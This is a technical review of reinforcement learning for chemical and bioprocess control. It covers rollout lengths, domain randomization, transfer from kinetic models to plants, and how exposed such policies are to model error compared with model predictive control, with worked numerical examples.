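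No study of a chemical or water-treatment plant appears to have compared rollout lengths systematically. *Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (2021) comes closest, with a test on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable patterns such as those in flame fronts. Rollouts of 8 steps worked better than rollouts of 3, 40 or 120 steps at almost every stage of training. Policies trained with rollouts of 40 or more steps remained hard to improve even after further training without the model. The best length for a plant with long delays could be very different.

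### Batches that pay at the end

A batch process may give no reward until the product is finished. If a batch has 60 steps and five-step rollouts start at random points, only about one in 12 reaches the end. In the others, the critic has to estimate the product's value. That value passes back through 12 successive estimates to reach the start of the batch, and if each one adds 2%, the estimate at the start is 27% too high. Leaving out the critic would be worse. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the shortest possible rollouts, with no value for later states, the best policy maximizes only the immediate reward.

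Robots that receive a reward only for completing a task face a similar problem. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer rollouts gave better policies throughout the range tested, possibly because more of them completed the task. Some batch processes avoid the conflict because they have few decisions. The lutein process that Mowbray and colleagues studied has six daily steps, so a six-step rollout covers the whole batch.

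### Corrections from recorded runs

Engineers can also make longer rollouts more accurate by tying them to real runs. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a recorded step and use the model only to predict how a different state or action would change the outcome:

$$x_{t+1} = \hat x_{t+1} + f(x_t,u_t) - f(\hat x_t,\hat u_t),$$

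where $f$ is the model's prediction and the hats mark recorded values. Suppose a reactor went from 320 to 321 K in one step, but the model predicts 320.4 K. For slightly cooler water, the model predicts 319.9 K. The corrected prediction is $321 + 319.9 - 320.4 = 320.5$ K. If the policy repeats the recorded actions from the same starting state, the rollout reproduces the recorded run exactly, however poor the model is.

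With 10-step rollouts, the corrections made little difference on one set of simulated robots. On another set, whose starting states varied more, the corrections let policies learn tasks on which a version of MBPO made little or no progress. One-step rollouts provided too little variety, which contradicts Janner and colleagues' finding that a single step is often enough.

The method needs recent runs of a policy close to the current one, so it suits gradual improvement. Batch plants that repeat nearly the same recipe could provide such runs. But the corrections do not fix the model's errors about the effects of new actions, which a policy exploits. In the phosphate example, the model with the wrong sign predicts that less dosing lowers phosphate. If the recorded dose is 2 units and the phosphate level is 2.0 mg/L, the corrected model predicts 1.5 mg/L at a dose of 1 unit, while the plant would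 reach 2.5 mg/L. Running that dose on the plant would reveal the mistake, but engineers would still have to refit the model to correct the sign.

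## Does training on many varied simulators produce a policy that works on the plant?

Training on many varied simulators can produce a policy that works on the plant if the plant behaves like some of them. This method, called *domain randomization*, uses many versions of a simulator with different parameter values. An action that earns a high reward only because one version has a wrong value will usually do badly in the others, so the policy is less likely to learn it. The policy can still learn to exploit an error that every version shares.

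### A new simulator for each run

Suppose the engineers of the one-setting reactor know that a side reaction starts above 90 °C but not how strong it is. They model the hourly profit above 90 °C as $2(T-80) - c\,(T-90)^2$. On the plant $c$ is 0.5, but they do not know this. Domain randomization then takes four steps:

1. Choose the uncertain parameters, here only $c$.
2. Set a range for each, such as 0 to 1.
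3. Draw a value at random at the start of each simulated run and keep it until the run ends.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average return over all the draws.

If $\xi$ stands for the drawn parameters, $\nu$ for the distribution they come from and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in that version, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

A more cautious aim is to maximise the average of the worst returns, such as the lowest fifth. In finance, this average is called *conditional value at risk*. The table shows the temperature each aim selects and what the plant then earns per hour.

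| Range of $c$ | Best average return | Best average over the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100 °C, loses 10 | 100 °C, loses 10 |
| 0 to 1 | 92 °C, earns 22 | 91.1 °C, earns 21.6 |
| 0 to 4 | 90.5 °C, earns 20.9 | 90.3 °C, earns 20.5 |

A range that misses the true value leads to a loss under both aims, while one that is too wide costs about 1 unit of profit. In the second row, the average gives the plant's best temperature only because the range happens to be centred on the true value.

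Averaging can also hide violations of a safety limit. If a policy never breaks the limit in nine versions of the simulator but breaks it ten times per run in the tenth, it averages one violation per run. On a plant like the tenth version, it would break the limit ten times per run. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues tested policies from ordinary domain randomization on a remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot. The policies met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines. The researchers then added a penalty wherever the simulators disagreed about the next state, much like the penalties on ensemble disagreement, and the new policies met the limit on both machines. The car's new policy drove more slowly but performed better at its task, because the old one often overshot the target.

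### Policies with memory

Suppose a reactor is 6 K too cold, and one unit of heating warms it by 1 K in half of the simulators and by 3 K in the other half. A policy that uses only the current temperature has to apply the same heating in both. The amount that minimises the average squared error is 2.4 units, which leaves the reactor 3.6 K too cold in the first half and 1.2 K too hot in the second. A policy that also uses its last action and the earlier temperature can determine how strongly the reactor responds to heating, and correct the rest of the error in the next step.

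McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, trained a policy of this kind to adjust the settings of simple feedback controllers. The simulated processes differed up to fourfold in *gain* (how far the output moves for a given action) and in speed of response. The policy's network had a memory of 100 numbers, which it carried from step to step. After training, two combinations of these numbers accounted for 98% of their variation and corresponded to the process's gain and speed, although the policy never received either value. At the start of a run, the memory was in a state similar to the one it reached when controlling a high-gain process, so the policy made small moves until it had received data on how the process responded.

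When the gain of a simulated process suddenly doubled, the mean squared tracking error was 0.0032 with the policy adjusting the settings and 0.0290 with the old settings left in place. For fast, high-gain processes, the settings came close to their final values after one change of target, but the slowest process to adapt needed 13 changes. Such a policy would have little to learn from at a plant that operators hold steady for weeks.

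### A laboratory tank and a simulated pH process

Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, tested domain randomization on a real laboratory rig. A pump fills an upper tank, which drains through a hole into a lower one. The policy sets the pump voltage every two seconds to bring the lower tank to a target level. Each simulator had its own random values for three ratios:

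- the area of each tank's drain hole relative to the tank's cross-section, from 0.0015 to 0.0024
- the strength of the pump relative to the upper tank's cross-section, from 0.07 to 0.17

By the equations in the paper, the voltage that holds a given level varies almost fourfold across these ranges.

The policy also received the *integrated error*, a running total of the gap between the target and the level, which serves as a simple form of memory. If the level stays too low, the total keeps growing, so a policy that responds to it keeps raising the voltage until the gap closes. A policy trained on one fixed simulator learned to ignore this total because it could learn the right voltage for each level in that simulator. Those voltages would be wrong on any tank with a different pump or drain. Training on varied simulators prevented this, because no single voltage for a given level worked in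 all of them.

Zhang and colleagues compared two policies trained on varied simulators. The first started from random behaviour, and the second started from an untuned proportional controller and learned a correction to it. In 500 simulators drawn from the training ranges, both did better than the untuned controller alone. The second policy tracked all five target levels well across the parameter range, though it sometimes oscillated before settling. On the real rig, which had noisy sensors and could overflow, the second policy reached the targets without further training and with less overshoot and oscillation than the first. The paper shows these results in plots and gives no numerical error values.

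The researchers then opened a valve that let water leak from the upper tank. No simulator had included such a leak, but both policies still reached the targets. This is encouraging, though the leak probably resembled something the policies had practised on. If a leak takes a fixed share of the water leaving the upper tank, it has the same steady effect on the lower tank as a weaker pump, and the policies had trained on a wide range of pump strengths. The researchers also did not test a single-simulator policy on the real rig, so how much the varied simulators helped there is unknown. Zhang and colleagues stress that an ordinary PID controller could handle these tanks.

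The paper's second case, which is harder for PID, was entirely simulated. The policy added hydrochloric acid to wastewater containing ammonia and sodium hydroxide to bring the pH to a target. The training simulators varied the strength of the acid supply and the flow of wastewater. In 500 simulators with values from the same ranges, the policy that started from a simple controller settled accurately on its targets, while that controller alone overshot by a lot. The paper names the wastewater's changing *buffer capacity*, its resistance to a change in pH, as a main difficulty of pH control. But the simulators did not vary the ammonia concentration, which affects that capacity, so these tests provide little evidence of how the policy would handle wastewater with more or less ammonia.

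### Four wrong reaction laws

Engineers can also vary the equations themselves. Rastegarpour, Feyzmahdavian and Isaksson did this at the engineering company ABB in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Robustness via Integrated Multiple-Model Adaptive Control*, with a simulated reactor as the plant. The plant's reaction rate was proportional to $C_A C_B$, the product of two concentrations, while the four training models used $C_A^2 C_B$, $C_B^2$, $C_A C_B^2$ and $C_A^2$. The training models also had wrong values for the two constants that determine how fast the reaction runs at each temperature.

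The method gives each model a probability $p_i$ and updates it at every step according to the model's latest prediction error $e_i$. With a single measurement the update is

$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i\,e^{-\Lambda e_i^2}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-\Lambda e_j^2}},$$

where $\Lambda$ sets how quickly the probabilities change. If two models start out equal, $\Lambda$ is 1 and their errors are 1 and 2, the better one has a probability of 95% after one step.

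The researchers compared three policies over ten simulated days, with a switch to a different product grade on day 5. The first, trained on the best single model, made the most profit but broke the limit on product density even before the switch. The second, trained on a weighted average of the four models' states, made slightly less profit but kept within the limit until the switch. Both violated the limit severely after the switch, which took the reactor outside the range where their models were valid. The third applied a weighted average of the actions of separate policies, one trained on each model. It was more reliable after the switch but took the most computation.

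Rastegarpour and colleagues offer a proof that averaging the actions keeps the plant within its limits if the plant is a weighted average of the models. As written, the proof covers only upper limits unless the plant responds linearly to actions. Suppose a quantity equals the square of the action and must stay between 0.9 and 1.1. Two policies that choose 1 and −1 both satisfy the limits, but their average action of 0 makes the quantity 0, which is below the lower limit.

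### Misjudged uncertainty

Engineers have to guess the ranges, and Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona (2022) measured the effect of wrong guesses in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes*. They trained a policy to assign eight customer orders to four production units, with random processing times and due dates. The return was negative and fell as total production time and lateness increased. They then ran the policy in simulated plants where the uncertainty differed from training, 500 times for each case.

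| Case | Error in processing-time range | Error in due dates | Average return | Average of worst fifth | Estimated chance of meeting the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0 | 0 | −75.3 | −101.1 | 0.99 |
| M1 | 0 | 1 | −74.8 | −101.3 | 0.98 |
| M2 | 0 | 2 | −73.8 | −99.9 | 0.99 |
| M3 | 1 | 0 | −76.0 | −106.8 | 0.95 |
| M4 | 1 | 1 | −77.3 | −104.4 | 0.95 |
| M5 | 1 | 2 | −78.0 | −105.6 | 0.95 |
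| M6 | 2 | 0 | −83.9 | −121.7 | 0.78 |
| M7 | 2 | 1 | −81.5 | −116.2 | 0.82 |
| M8 | 2 | 2 | −83.4 | −118.5 | 0.82 |

Errors in the due dates made almost no difference, possibly because the policy receives the current estimate of each due date as an input. Errors in processing times did more harm, and they affected the constraint far more than the average return. In M6 to M8, the average return was about 8% to 11% worse, but the chance of violating the constraint rose from about 1% to around 20%.

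The study also trained policies to maximize the average of their worst fifth of returns. Each candidate policy ran 50 times, so its ten worst runs decided its score. In four of six versions of the problem, these policies had a better worst-fifth average than policies trained on the overall average. In the version with every source of uncertainty, that figure improved from −101.1 to −96.7. Mowbray and colleagues ran only the policy trained on the overall average in cases M1 to M8, so it is unknown whether training on the worst fifth would have reduced the violations there.

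### Ranges that are too wide

Widening every parameter range in response to results like these can make policies overly cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave cautiously even on a machine that matches the standard model. *PIN-WM* (2025) similarly criticises sampling parameters uniformly, because this can cover far more variation than exists in the real world. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that wide ranges can also destabilise training.

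When performance falls as the ranges widen, the cause may be harder test conditions rather than a more conservative policy. Espinel-Ríos, Walser and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control*, simulated bacteria that produce fatty acids. They varied the starting conditions and two rates of protein production, and trained a policy at each level of variation. As that level rose from 0 to 25%, the average final concentration under these policies fell 15%, from 2.27 to 1.93 g/L. Under a fixed recipe, which involved no training, it fell 14%, from 1.61 to 1.38 g/L, so most of the loss probably came from the harder test conditions. Running the policy trained at 25% variation on the unvaried simulator would show how much its conservatism lowers the concentration.

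### Fitting the ranges to plant records

Plant records can help to set the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that looks for the distribution of parameters under which the recorded transitions are most likely:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{(x,u,x')} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[P_\xi(x' \mid x,u)\right].$$

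Here $P_\xi(x' \mid x,u)$ is the probability that version $\xi$ gives to the recorded next state $x'$ after action $u$ in state $x$. The policy then trains on simulators drawn from $\hat p$. Fickinger and colleagues prove that $\hat p$ narrows to the plant's true parameters as the records grow, provided that the simulator matches the plant for some parameter values and the records contain enough information to identify them.

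Records from the one-setting reactor fail the second condition because they all come from below 90 °C, where the side reaction has no effect and every value of $c$ fits equally well. The method could return a narrow range around 0.05, and training would then choose 100 °C. For such cases, the paper proves only that the result approaches the set of distributions that cannot be distinguished using the records. Engineers should therefore narrow the range of a parameter only if they can identify it from the records, and keep a wide range for $c$ until they have data from a trial above 90 °C.

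Randomizing over well-chosen ranges has some theoretical support. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, a policy trained on a suitable distribution of simulators has a loss that shrinks as fast as possible as data accumulate. The paper's guarantee for worst-case designs is weaker, and it conjectures that this is because those designs are cautious. Most chemical reactors are not linear, so these results are only a rough guide.

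### An effect missing from every version

Suppose nobody suspects the side reaction, so the engineers vary only the profit per degree, between 1 and 3. The most profitable temperature is then 100 °C in every version, as with the ensemble of straight-line models, and adding more versions or using bad-case training would not change this. Memory would not help either, because in training the best response to any observation was to keep heating.

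A simulator has *parameter error* if some setting of its parameters would match the plant, and *structural error* if none would. Espinel-Ríos and colleagues suggest that randomly varying the parameters can also make up for wrong or oversimplified assumptions. This works when changing a parameter has much the same effect as whatever the simulator leaves out, as when a weaker pump stands in for a leak. In their simulator, too much of one enzyme poisons the bacteria, and the policy learned to keep the enzyme's average level below the toxic threshold. If the equations had left out the toxicity, the policy could not have learned this from variation in the two production rates.

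According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), varying the simulator's dynamics was also not enough to make a policy work on a real four-legged robot in a 2018 study. The researchers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then varied only what remained uncertain.

Engineers who suspect a missing effect can add it to some of the simulators, but training for the best average return may still produce a policy that doesn't account for it. Suppose a tenth of the reactor simulators include the side reaction at its true strength and the rest leave it out. The average return is still highest at 100 °C, because the gains in the simulators without the reaction outweigh the losses in those with it. Training on the worst fifth instead produces a policy that runs the reactor at 94 °C, where the plant earns 20 an hour.

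## What happens when a batch bioprocess policy moves from a kinetic model to the plant?

In the main study of this question, a policy's return was 0.64 in its training model and 0.591 on a simulated plant after four rounds of correction, which took 100 batches in total. A later study controlled a real culture, but it regulated acidity, which instruments measure continuously, rather than the final yield of a batch.

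### Growth, yield and light

A *kinetic model* describes how fast cells grow, take up nutrients and make product. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use one for a cyanobacterium that makes phycocyanin, a natural food colouring. With $X$ for biomass, $N$ for nitrate, $I$ for light intensity and $F$ for the nitrate feed, growth follows

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \mu X, \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = -Y\mu X + F, \qquad \mu = \mu_m\,\frac{I}{I + k_s + I^2/k_i}\,\frac{N}{N + K_N}.$$

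The last fraction is the *Monod* term, which slows growth as the nutrient runs out. It equals one half when $N$ equals the *half-saturation constant* $K_N$, here 393 mg/L. The *yield coefficient* $Y$ is the amount of nitrate the cells take up for each gram of new biomass, here 504 mg. The fraction with $I$ describes how dim light limits growth and very bright light inhibits it. With the published constants, growth is fastest at about 283 µmol of light per square metre per second, but pigment production is fastest at about 137. The best light schedule therefore depends on several constants.

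### Why the constants change

Related strains can have quite different constants. *Exploring the metabolic burden of surfactin biosynthesis* fitted a kinetic model to three strains of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Their maximum growth rates ranged from 0.501 to 0.623 per hour, and their biomass yields from 0.206 to 0.269 grams per gram of substrate. After ten hours of unrestricted growth, the difference in growth rate alone would give the fastest strain 3.4 times the biomass of the slowest.

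Repeated runs of the same process also differ. *Model-based intensification of CHO cell cultures* fitted a model separately to four replicate runs, and the death-rate constant ranged from 0.0136 to 0.0275. Fitting all four runs together gave 0.0209 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. That standard deviation measures uncertainty in the shared estimate rather than variation between batches, so a domain randomization range based on it would exclude the values from three of the four runs.

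Half-saturation constants are especially hard to estimate. *Advancing hybrid modeling of Saccharomyces cerevisiae fermentation with mixed carbon sources* notes that batch data often contain little information about them. The nutrient is plentiful for most of a batch and then runs out quickly, so few measurements fall in the range where the constant matters. At a sugar concentration of 10 g/L, a constant of 0.05 g/L gives 99.5% of maximum growth and a constant of 0.5 g/L gives 95%. At 0.1 g/L of sugar, the figures are 67% and 17%. A reward that deducts the cost of sugar favors low concentrations, where a constant that is too small makes the model overestimate growth the most.

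Cells can also adapt during a run. *High throughput parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* reports a half-saturation constant for a food fungus about ten times an earlier published value, although the two models used different units and structures. One suggested reason is that the earlier cultures ran long enough for the cells to become better at using scarce sugar. Moving to a larger tank also changes the constants, because mixing is less even and light reaches a smaller share of the cells.

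### Tens of batches

Few plants can supply enough data to track these changes. In *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*, Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the cost and duration of each run, and to the practice of moving products between sites, which leaves each site with a short history. One model in *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025) started from 34 earlier runs. Sharing data between companies does not help much yet because, according to *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* (2026), curated records of fed-batch runs (in which operators add nutrients along the way) are very rarely public. Hybrid models such as the one in *Fed-batch bioprocess prediction and dynamic optimization from hybrid modelling and transfer learning* (2025) need less data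 than models fitted only to data, but they still need some from the new plant.

If a batch takes 200 hours, a single reactor can complete at most 43 batches a year. Any method that corrects a policy on the plant has to work with roughly that many batches a year.

### Correcting a policy between batches

Petsagkourakis and colleagues proposed *transfer learning* for this, which means reusing most of what a network learned on one task when training it on a related one. Their method has four steps:

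1. Train the policy on a simplified model, using 100 rounds of 800 simulated batches.
2. Freeze the network's early layers.
3. Run 25 batches on the plant and use their returns to update the last layers, with the same policy-gradient formula as before.
4. Repeat step 3.

The policy is a recurrent network, which also receives earlier states and actions. An update based on 25 batches is between five and six times as noisy as one based on 800, and if every layer could change, the noise could push the policy towards much worse actions. Freezing the early layers should reduce this risk, but the researchers report no run without freezing, so its benefit is unknown. Freezing could also do harm, because the frozen layers still process the measurements in the way that suited the simplified model.

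In the first case study, light $u_1$ turns a reactant $y_1$ into a product $y_2$, and $u_2$ is the inflow. The policy sets both ten times per batch, and its return is the amount of product at the end. In both versions, light uses up the reactant at a rate $r = u_1(1 + u_1/2)\,y_1$. The training model is

$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = u_2 - r, \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = (u_1 - u_2)\,y_1.$$

With $w$ for the product's share of the mixture, $y_2/(y_1+y_2)$, the simulated plant is

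$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = \frac{w\,u_2}{2} - r, \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = (u_1 - 0.7u_2)\,y_1.$$

The simulated plant also adds random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.02 to both concentrations.

The two versions differ most in their inflow terms. Suppose $y_1$ is 0.6, $y_2$ is 0.2 and $u_2$ is 1. The inflow then adds reactant at a rate of 1 in the training model but only 0.125 on the simulated plant, because the product makes up a quarter of the mixture. It also removes product, at a rate of 0.6 in the model and 0.42 on the plant. Overstating the added reactant tends to make the policy feed too much, and overstating the lost product too little. The error is structural, because the training model has no term for the mixture and so no change of constants would make it match the plant.

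In the training model, the policy reached a return of 0.64, matching the best value that a conventional optimiser found. On the simulated plant, it reached 0.591 after four updates. The best possible return there without disturbances was 0.583, so most of the drop from 0.64 was unavoidable, because no policy could make the plant produce as much as the model predicted. The gap between the uncorrected policy's return and the plant's best return would therefore be a better measure of exploitation than this drop. Petsagkourakis and colleagues plot the uncorrected policy's return but do not give its value. They report that it already beat an NMPC controller, and suggest that fewer batches might have been enough.

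According to the paper's conclusion, there were four updates of 25 batches each, or 100 batches in total, although another passage could be read as giving 25 as the total. At 200 hours per batch, 100 batches would occupy one reactor for more than two years.

### A return above the optimum

Chance could explain why the policy scored 0.591, above the optimum of 0.583. If the simulation adds a disturbance to the product at each of the ten steps, the final amount varies between batches with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The average of 25 batches then has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the difference of 0.008.

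A policy can also beat this optimum without luck, because 0.583 is the best return for a plant with no disturbances. Suppose a batch's return is $sa - a^2/2$, where $a$ is the light setting and $s$ is the condition of the culture. If $s$ is always 1, the best setting is 1 and the return is 0.50. If $s$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 and the policy can measure it, the best setting is $a = s$. The return is then 0.32 or 0.72, which averages 0.52. The policy gains more from good batches than it loses from bad ones because it adjusts to each.

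In a second case study, the researchers kept the same training model but made the plant's product concentration fluctuate continuously. The policy adapted in fewer updates than before and again outperformed NMPC.

### Phycocyanin

The third case study used the cyanobacterium model. The policy could set the light between 120 and 400 µmol per square metre per second and the nitrate feed between 0 and 40 mg/L per hour, with a small penalty for changing either. After training on 50,000 simulated batches, it outperformed NMPC in 100 batches on the simulated plant. Planning with NMPC took two to four minutes, mainly because pigment production switches on and off.

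This case provides less evidence about wrong models than the first, even though its equations are more realistic. The training model had the same equations and constants as the plant and lacked only the noise and a small oscillating disturbance, so the case doesn't show how the policy would perform if the model's growth rate or yield were wrong.

In the published equations, an on-off switch allows the cells to make pigment only when nitrate is at or below 500 mg/L and biomass is at least 10 g/L. More nitrate speeds up both growth and pigment production, so a policy can make more pigment in the model by keeping nitrate just under 500 mg/L once biomass reaches 10 g/L. If the real nitrate threshold were 450 mg/L, a culture held at 499 mg/L would make no pigment.

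### Acidity in a real algae pond

In *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) worked with a real 80 m² open pond of microalgae in Almería, Spain. Algae raise the pH as they take up carbon dioxide, and the controller lowers it by injecting more of the gas. The policy set the injection rate every ten seconds, with a target pH of 8.

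The policy learned from four days of records of a PID controller on the same pond, without a kinetic model. This avoids simulator errors, but the critic can still overestimate the value of actions that the PID controller never took. The paper's title refers to *behaviour cloning*, or imitating recorded actions, but the published algorithm only adjusts the policy to raise the critic's estimate and has no term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

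The policy then ran the pond for eight days in June 2025, and the researchers retrained it briefly each night. The pH overshot its target at the start of the first day, but overshot much less on the second, when conditions were similar. The largest deviation caused by a disturbance was 0.11, on the fifth day, and over the last three days it was 0.08. These figures leave out a sensor recalibration and some lost connections. Under the PID controller, the largest deviation in the four days of records was 0.27. The comparison is rough because the two controllers ran on different days, but the policy's days were hotter and had more disturbances.

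The improvements reported in the paper's abstract were measured in a simulated pond. The policy learned from two days of PID control in April weather and was tested on three days of November weather.

| Controller on the simulated pond | Accumulated pH error | Total change in injection rate |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 2,339 | 302 |
| Policy without nightly retraining | 2,277 | 150 |
| Policy with nightly retraining | 2,162 | 140 |

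Retraining accounts for most of the 8% reduction in error but very little of the 54% reduction in control effort. Control effort is measured here by changes in the injection rate, so the policy did not necessarily use 54% less carbon dioxide. The journal version, *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), adds a comparison with MPC, also in simulation, in which the policy's error was 6% lower.

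The test on the real pond shows that a policy can improve safely on a living culture when feedback is fast. Ten hours of operation give 3,600 measured steps, so each night's retraining has plenty of new data. A batch process rewarded at the end gives one return in 200 hours. The pond policy also needed only a short effective horizon, which its discount factor of 0.9 set at ten steps, or 100 seconds.

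### Learning from past batches

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Bioprocess Optimization with Historical Data* (Wang, Kontoravdi and Del Rio Chanona) applied a similar approach to phycocyanin production. It trained a policy on fixed records with a method that penalises high value estimates for actions outside the data, then tuned the policy through further runs. The tuned policy scored higher than the untuned one, and both scored higher than a policy that imitated the records.

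The whole study took place in simulation. The "historical data" were 1,000 simulated batches with varied starting concentrations and actions chosen by an optimiser. Real records would contain worse decisions and far fewer batches, because 1,000 batches at 200 hours each would take one reactor almost 23 years. The same kinetic model produced the data, the tuning runs and the final tests. The study therefore shows that tuning can make a cautious policy less cautious, but it did not test whether the policy could recover from a wrong model.

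### Penicillin

Simethy, Bauer and colleagues, in *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production*, trained and tested a policy in IndPenSim, a simulator of an industrial fermenter. In each 230-hour batch, a fixed recipe controlled the first 70 hours, and the policy then set six actions every hour based on nine measurements. Training took about 312 simulated batches.

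In the IndPenSim simulator, the policy's average yield was 67% higher than a conventional recipe's. An earlier study using the same simulator reported a 37% gain for nonlinear model predictive control, even though that controller had access to every simulated variable. The larger gain may be genuine, because the two studies used different settings. It may also come from operating conditions where nobody has compared the simulator with a real fermenter. Earlier researchers checked IndPenSim against historical batches, but those batches did not follow this policy.

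The training method limits how much information the policy can take from its measurements, which favours actions with predictable results. This could discourage the policy from exploiting erratic behaviour in a simulator, but it would not discourage it from exploiting a consistent error, such as a growth rate that is always too high.

One policy showed signs of fragility even in the simulator it was trained on. When the researchers changed the starting concentration of a key ingredient, the policy broke the viscosity limit and the batch ended early. The same policy completed the batch, with a higher yield, when it acted every two hours instead of every hour. The researchers also found that a Python version of IndPenSim gave different results from the original MATLAB version, so they trained on the original. Running the finished policy in the Python version would have been an easy way to test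 its sensitivity to model error, but they do not report doing so.

Their paper describes the earlier work by Petsagkourakis and colleagues as "fine-tuning with real data". That data came from a simulated plant, and no one has yet confirmed the result in a real fermenter.

### The first batches

Corrections between batches do not protect the batches run before the first correction. With an update every 25 batches, a plant would first run for about seven months on a policy based entirely on the model. Operators would step in sooner if something went badly wrong, but laboratories usually measure product quality only after a batch has finished (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026, *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*).

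In a simulated phycocyanin process, Pan and colleagues found that a policy without back-offs had an 82% chance of breaking a limit in any given batch. Adding back-offs cut the chance to 1% and lowered the return only from 0.169 to 0.166, so the policy became much safer with little loss of product.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) calculate such margins before the plant runs. They simulate many batches, measure how far each constrained quantity strays from its average, and set a margin that covers most of the variation. They then scale all the margins up or down until they can be confident that enough batches meet every limit. For 99% confidence that 99% of batches are safe, this takes 459 simulated batches in a row without a violation. Tests on the plant itself could not meet this standard,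 since 25 safe batches in a row would show, with the same confidence, only that at least 83% are safe.

These margins cover only the uncertainty the engineers put into the model. Suppose the real cells take up 10% less nitrate per gram of biomass than the model assumes. A culture that grows by 5 g/L would then leave about 250 mg/L more nitrate than predicted, and a margin sized for sensor noise would not cover the difference.

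Lin and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping a conventional controller involved. *Iterative learning control* adjusts each batch according to the errors in the one before. It predicts the next batch by adding the expected effect of any change in the actions to the last batch's measurements, so the prediction already includes any disturbance that repeats in every batch. Lin and colleagues use this controller to guide the policy's training, then apply a weighted average of the two controllers' actions on the plant. If the policy chose a feed rate of 40 and the conventional controller chose 20, a 20% weight on the policy would give 24. Engineers could increase the policy's weight as good batches accumulate.

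However, keeping a policy close to past practice can limit how much it improves production. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* restricted a policy to feed rates similar to those in a real plant's records and tested it on a surrogate model fitted to those records. Over a simulated year, average biogas production rose from 10,105 to 10,140 m³ a day, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Batches run this cautiously would also reveal little about the model's errors under other conditions, which engineers would need to know before trying a less cautious policy.

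## Is reinforcement learning more exposed to model error than model predictive control?

Neither method is always more exposed to model error. MPC can use measurements to correct some errors while it runs, and engineers can prepare a reinforcement-learning policy for errors by including them in its training. Most published comparisons use only one of these techniques, so their results depend heavily on the set-up.

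### What MPC can correct

Model predictive control (MPC) also chooses the actions with the best predicted result, so it can exploit errors in its model. In the one-setting reactor, an MPC controller that maximised predicted profit would go to 100 °C, as the policy did. But MPC may search less widely than reinforcement learning. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, note that solvers based on derivatives generally converge to a local optimum. A solver that starts from its previous plan might never reach a distant error in the model that training would find over thousands of varied runs.

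The main advantage of MPC is that it replans after every measurement. Many controllers also use *offset correction*, which means they subtract the model's prediction from the measurement and add the difference to all future predictions. Suppose a treatment plant has 4 mg/L of phosphate before dosing and a target of 2 mg/L. The model assumes that each unit of iron salt removes 0.5 mg/L, but the latest delivery is weak, and each unit removes only 0.4 mg/L.

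| Plan | Dose | Model without correction (mg/L) | Measured (mg/L) | New offset (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 1.60 | 2.08 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 4.96 | 1.52 | 2.02 | 0.50 |

The dose approaches the correct value of 5 units, even though the model's removal rate is still wrong. A policy that learned one dose for each load would stay at 2.4 mg/L. A policy that also receives the running total of past errors, as the policies for the laboratory tanks do, can make a similar correction.

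Offset correction fixes the predicted level but not the predicted effect of an action. Suppose the model has the wrong sign for the effect of dose, as in the earlier closed-loop example, and predicts phosphate as $1 + 0.5 \times \text{dose}$. The controller first doses 2 units. If the salt has its normal strength, the plant settles at 3 mg/L, so the controller adds an offset of 1 and cuts the dose to zero. Phosphate then rises to 4 mg/L, and the controller would cut the dose further if it could. The correction also fails in the one-setting reactor, because subtracting 50 from every predicted profit still leaves 100 °C with the highest predicted profit.

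MPC's limits are explicit, so engineers can lower a reactor's temperature limit from 327 to 325 K by changing one number, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy usually needs retraining. But the MPC limit applies to the predicted temperature, so the plant can still exceed it when the model is wrong.

### What a policy can prepare for

MPC needs a model that it can solve between one action and the next, and derivative-based solvers also need the model to be smooth. Reiter and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning policy needs its simulator only during training, so the simulator can be slow and contain abrupt switches. MPC may therefore have to use a simpler and less accurate model of the same plant.

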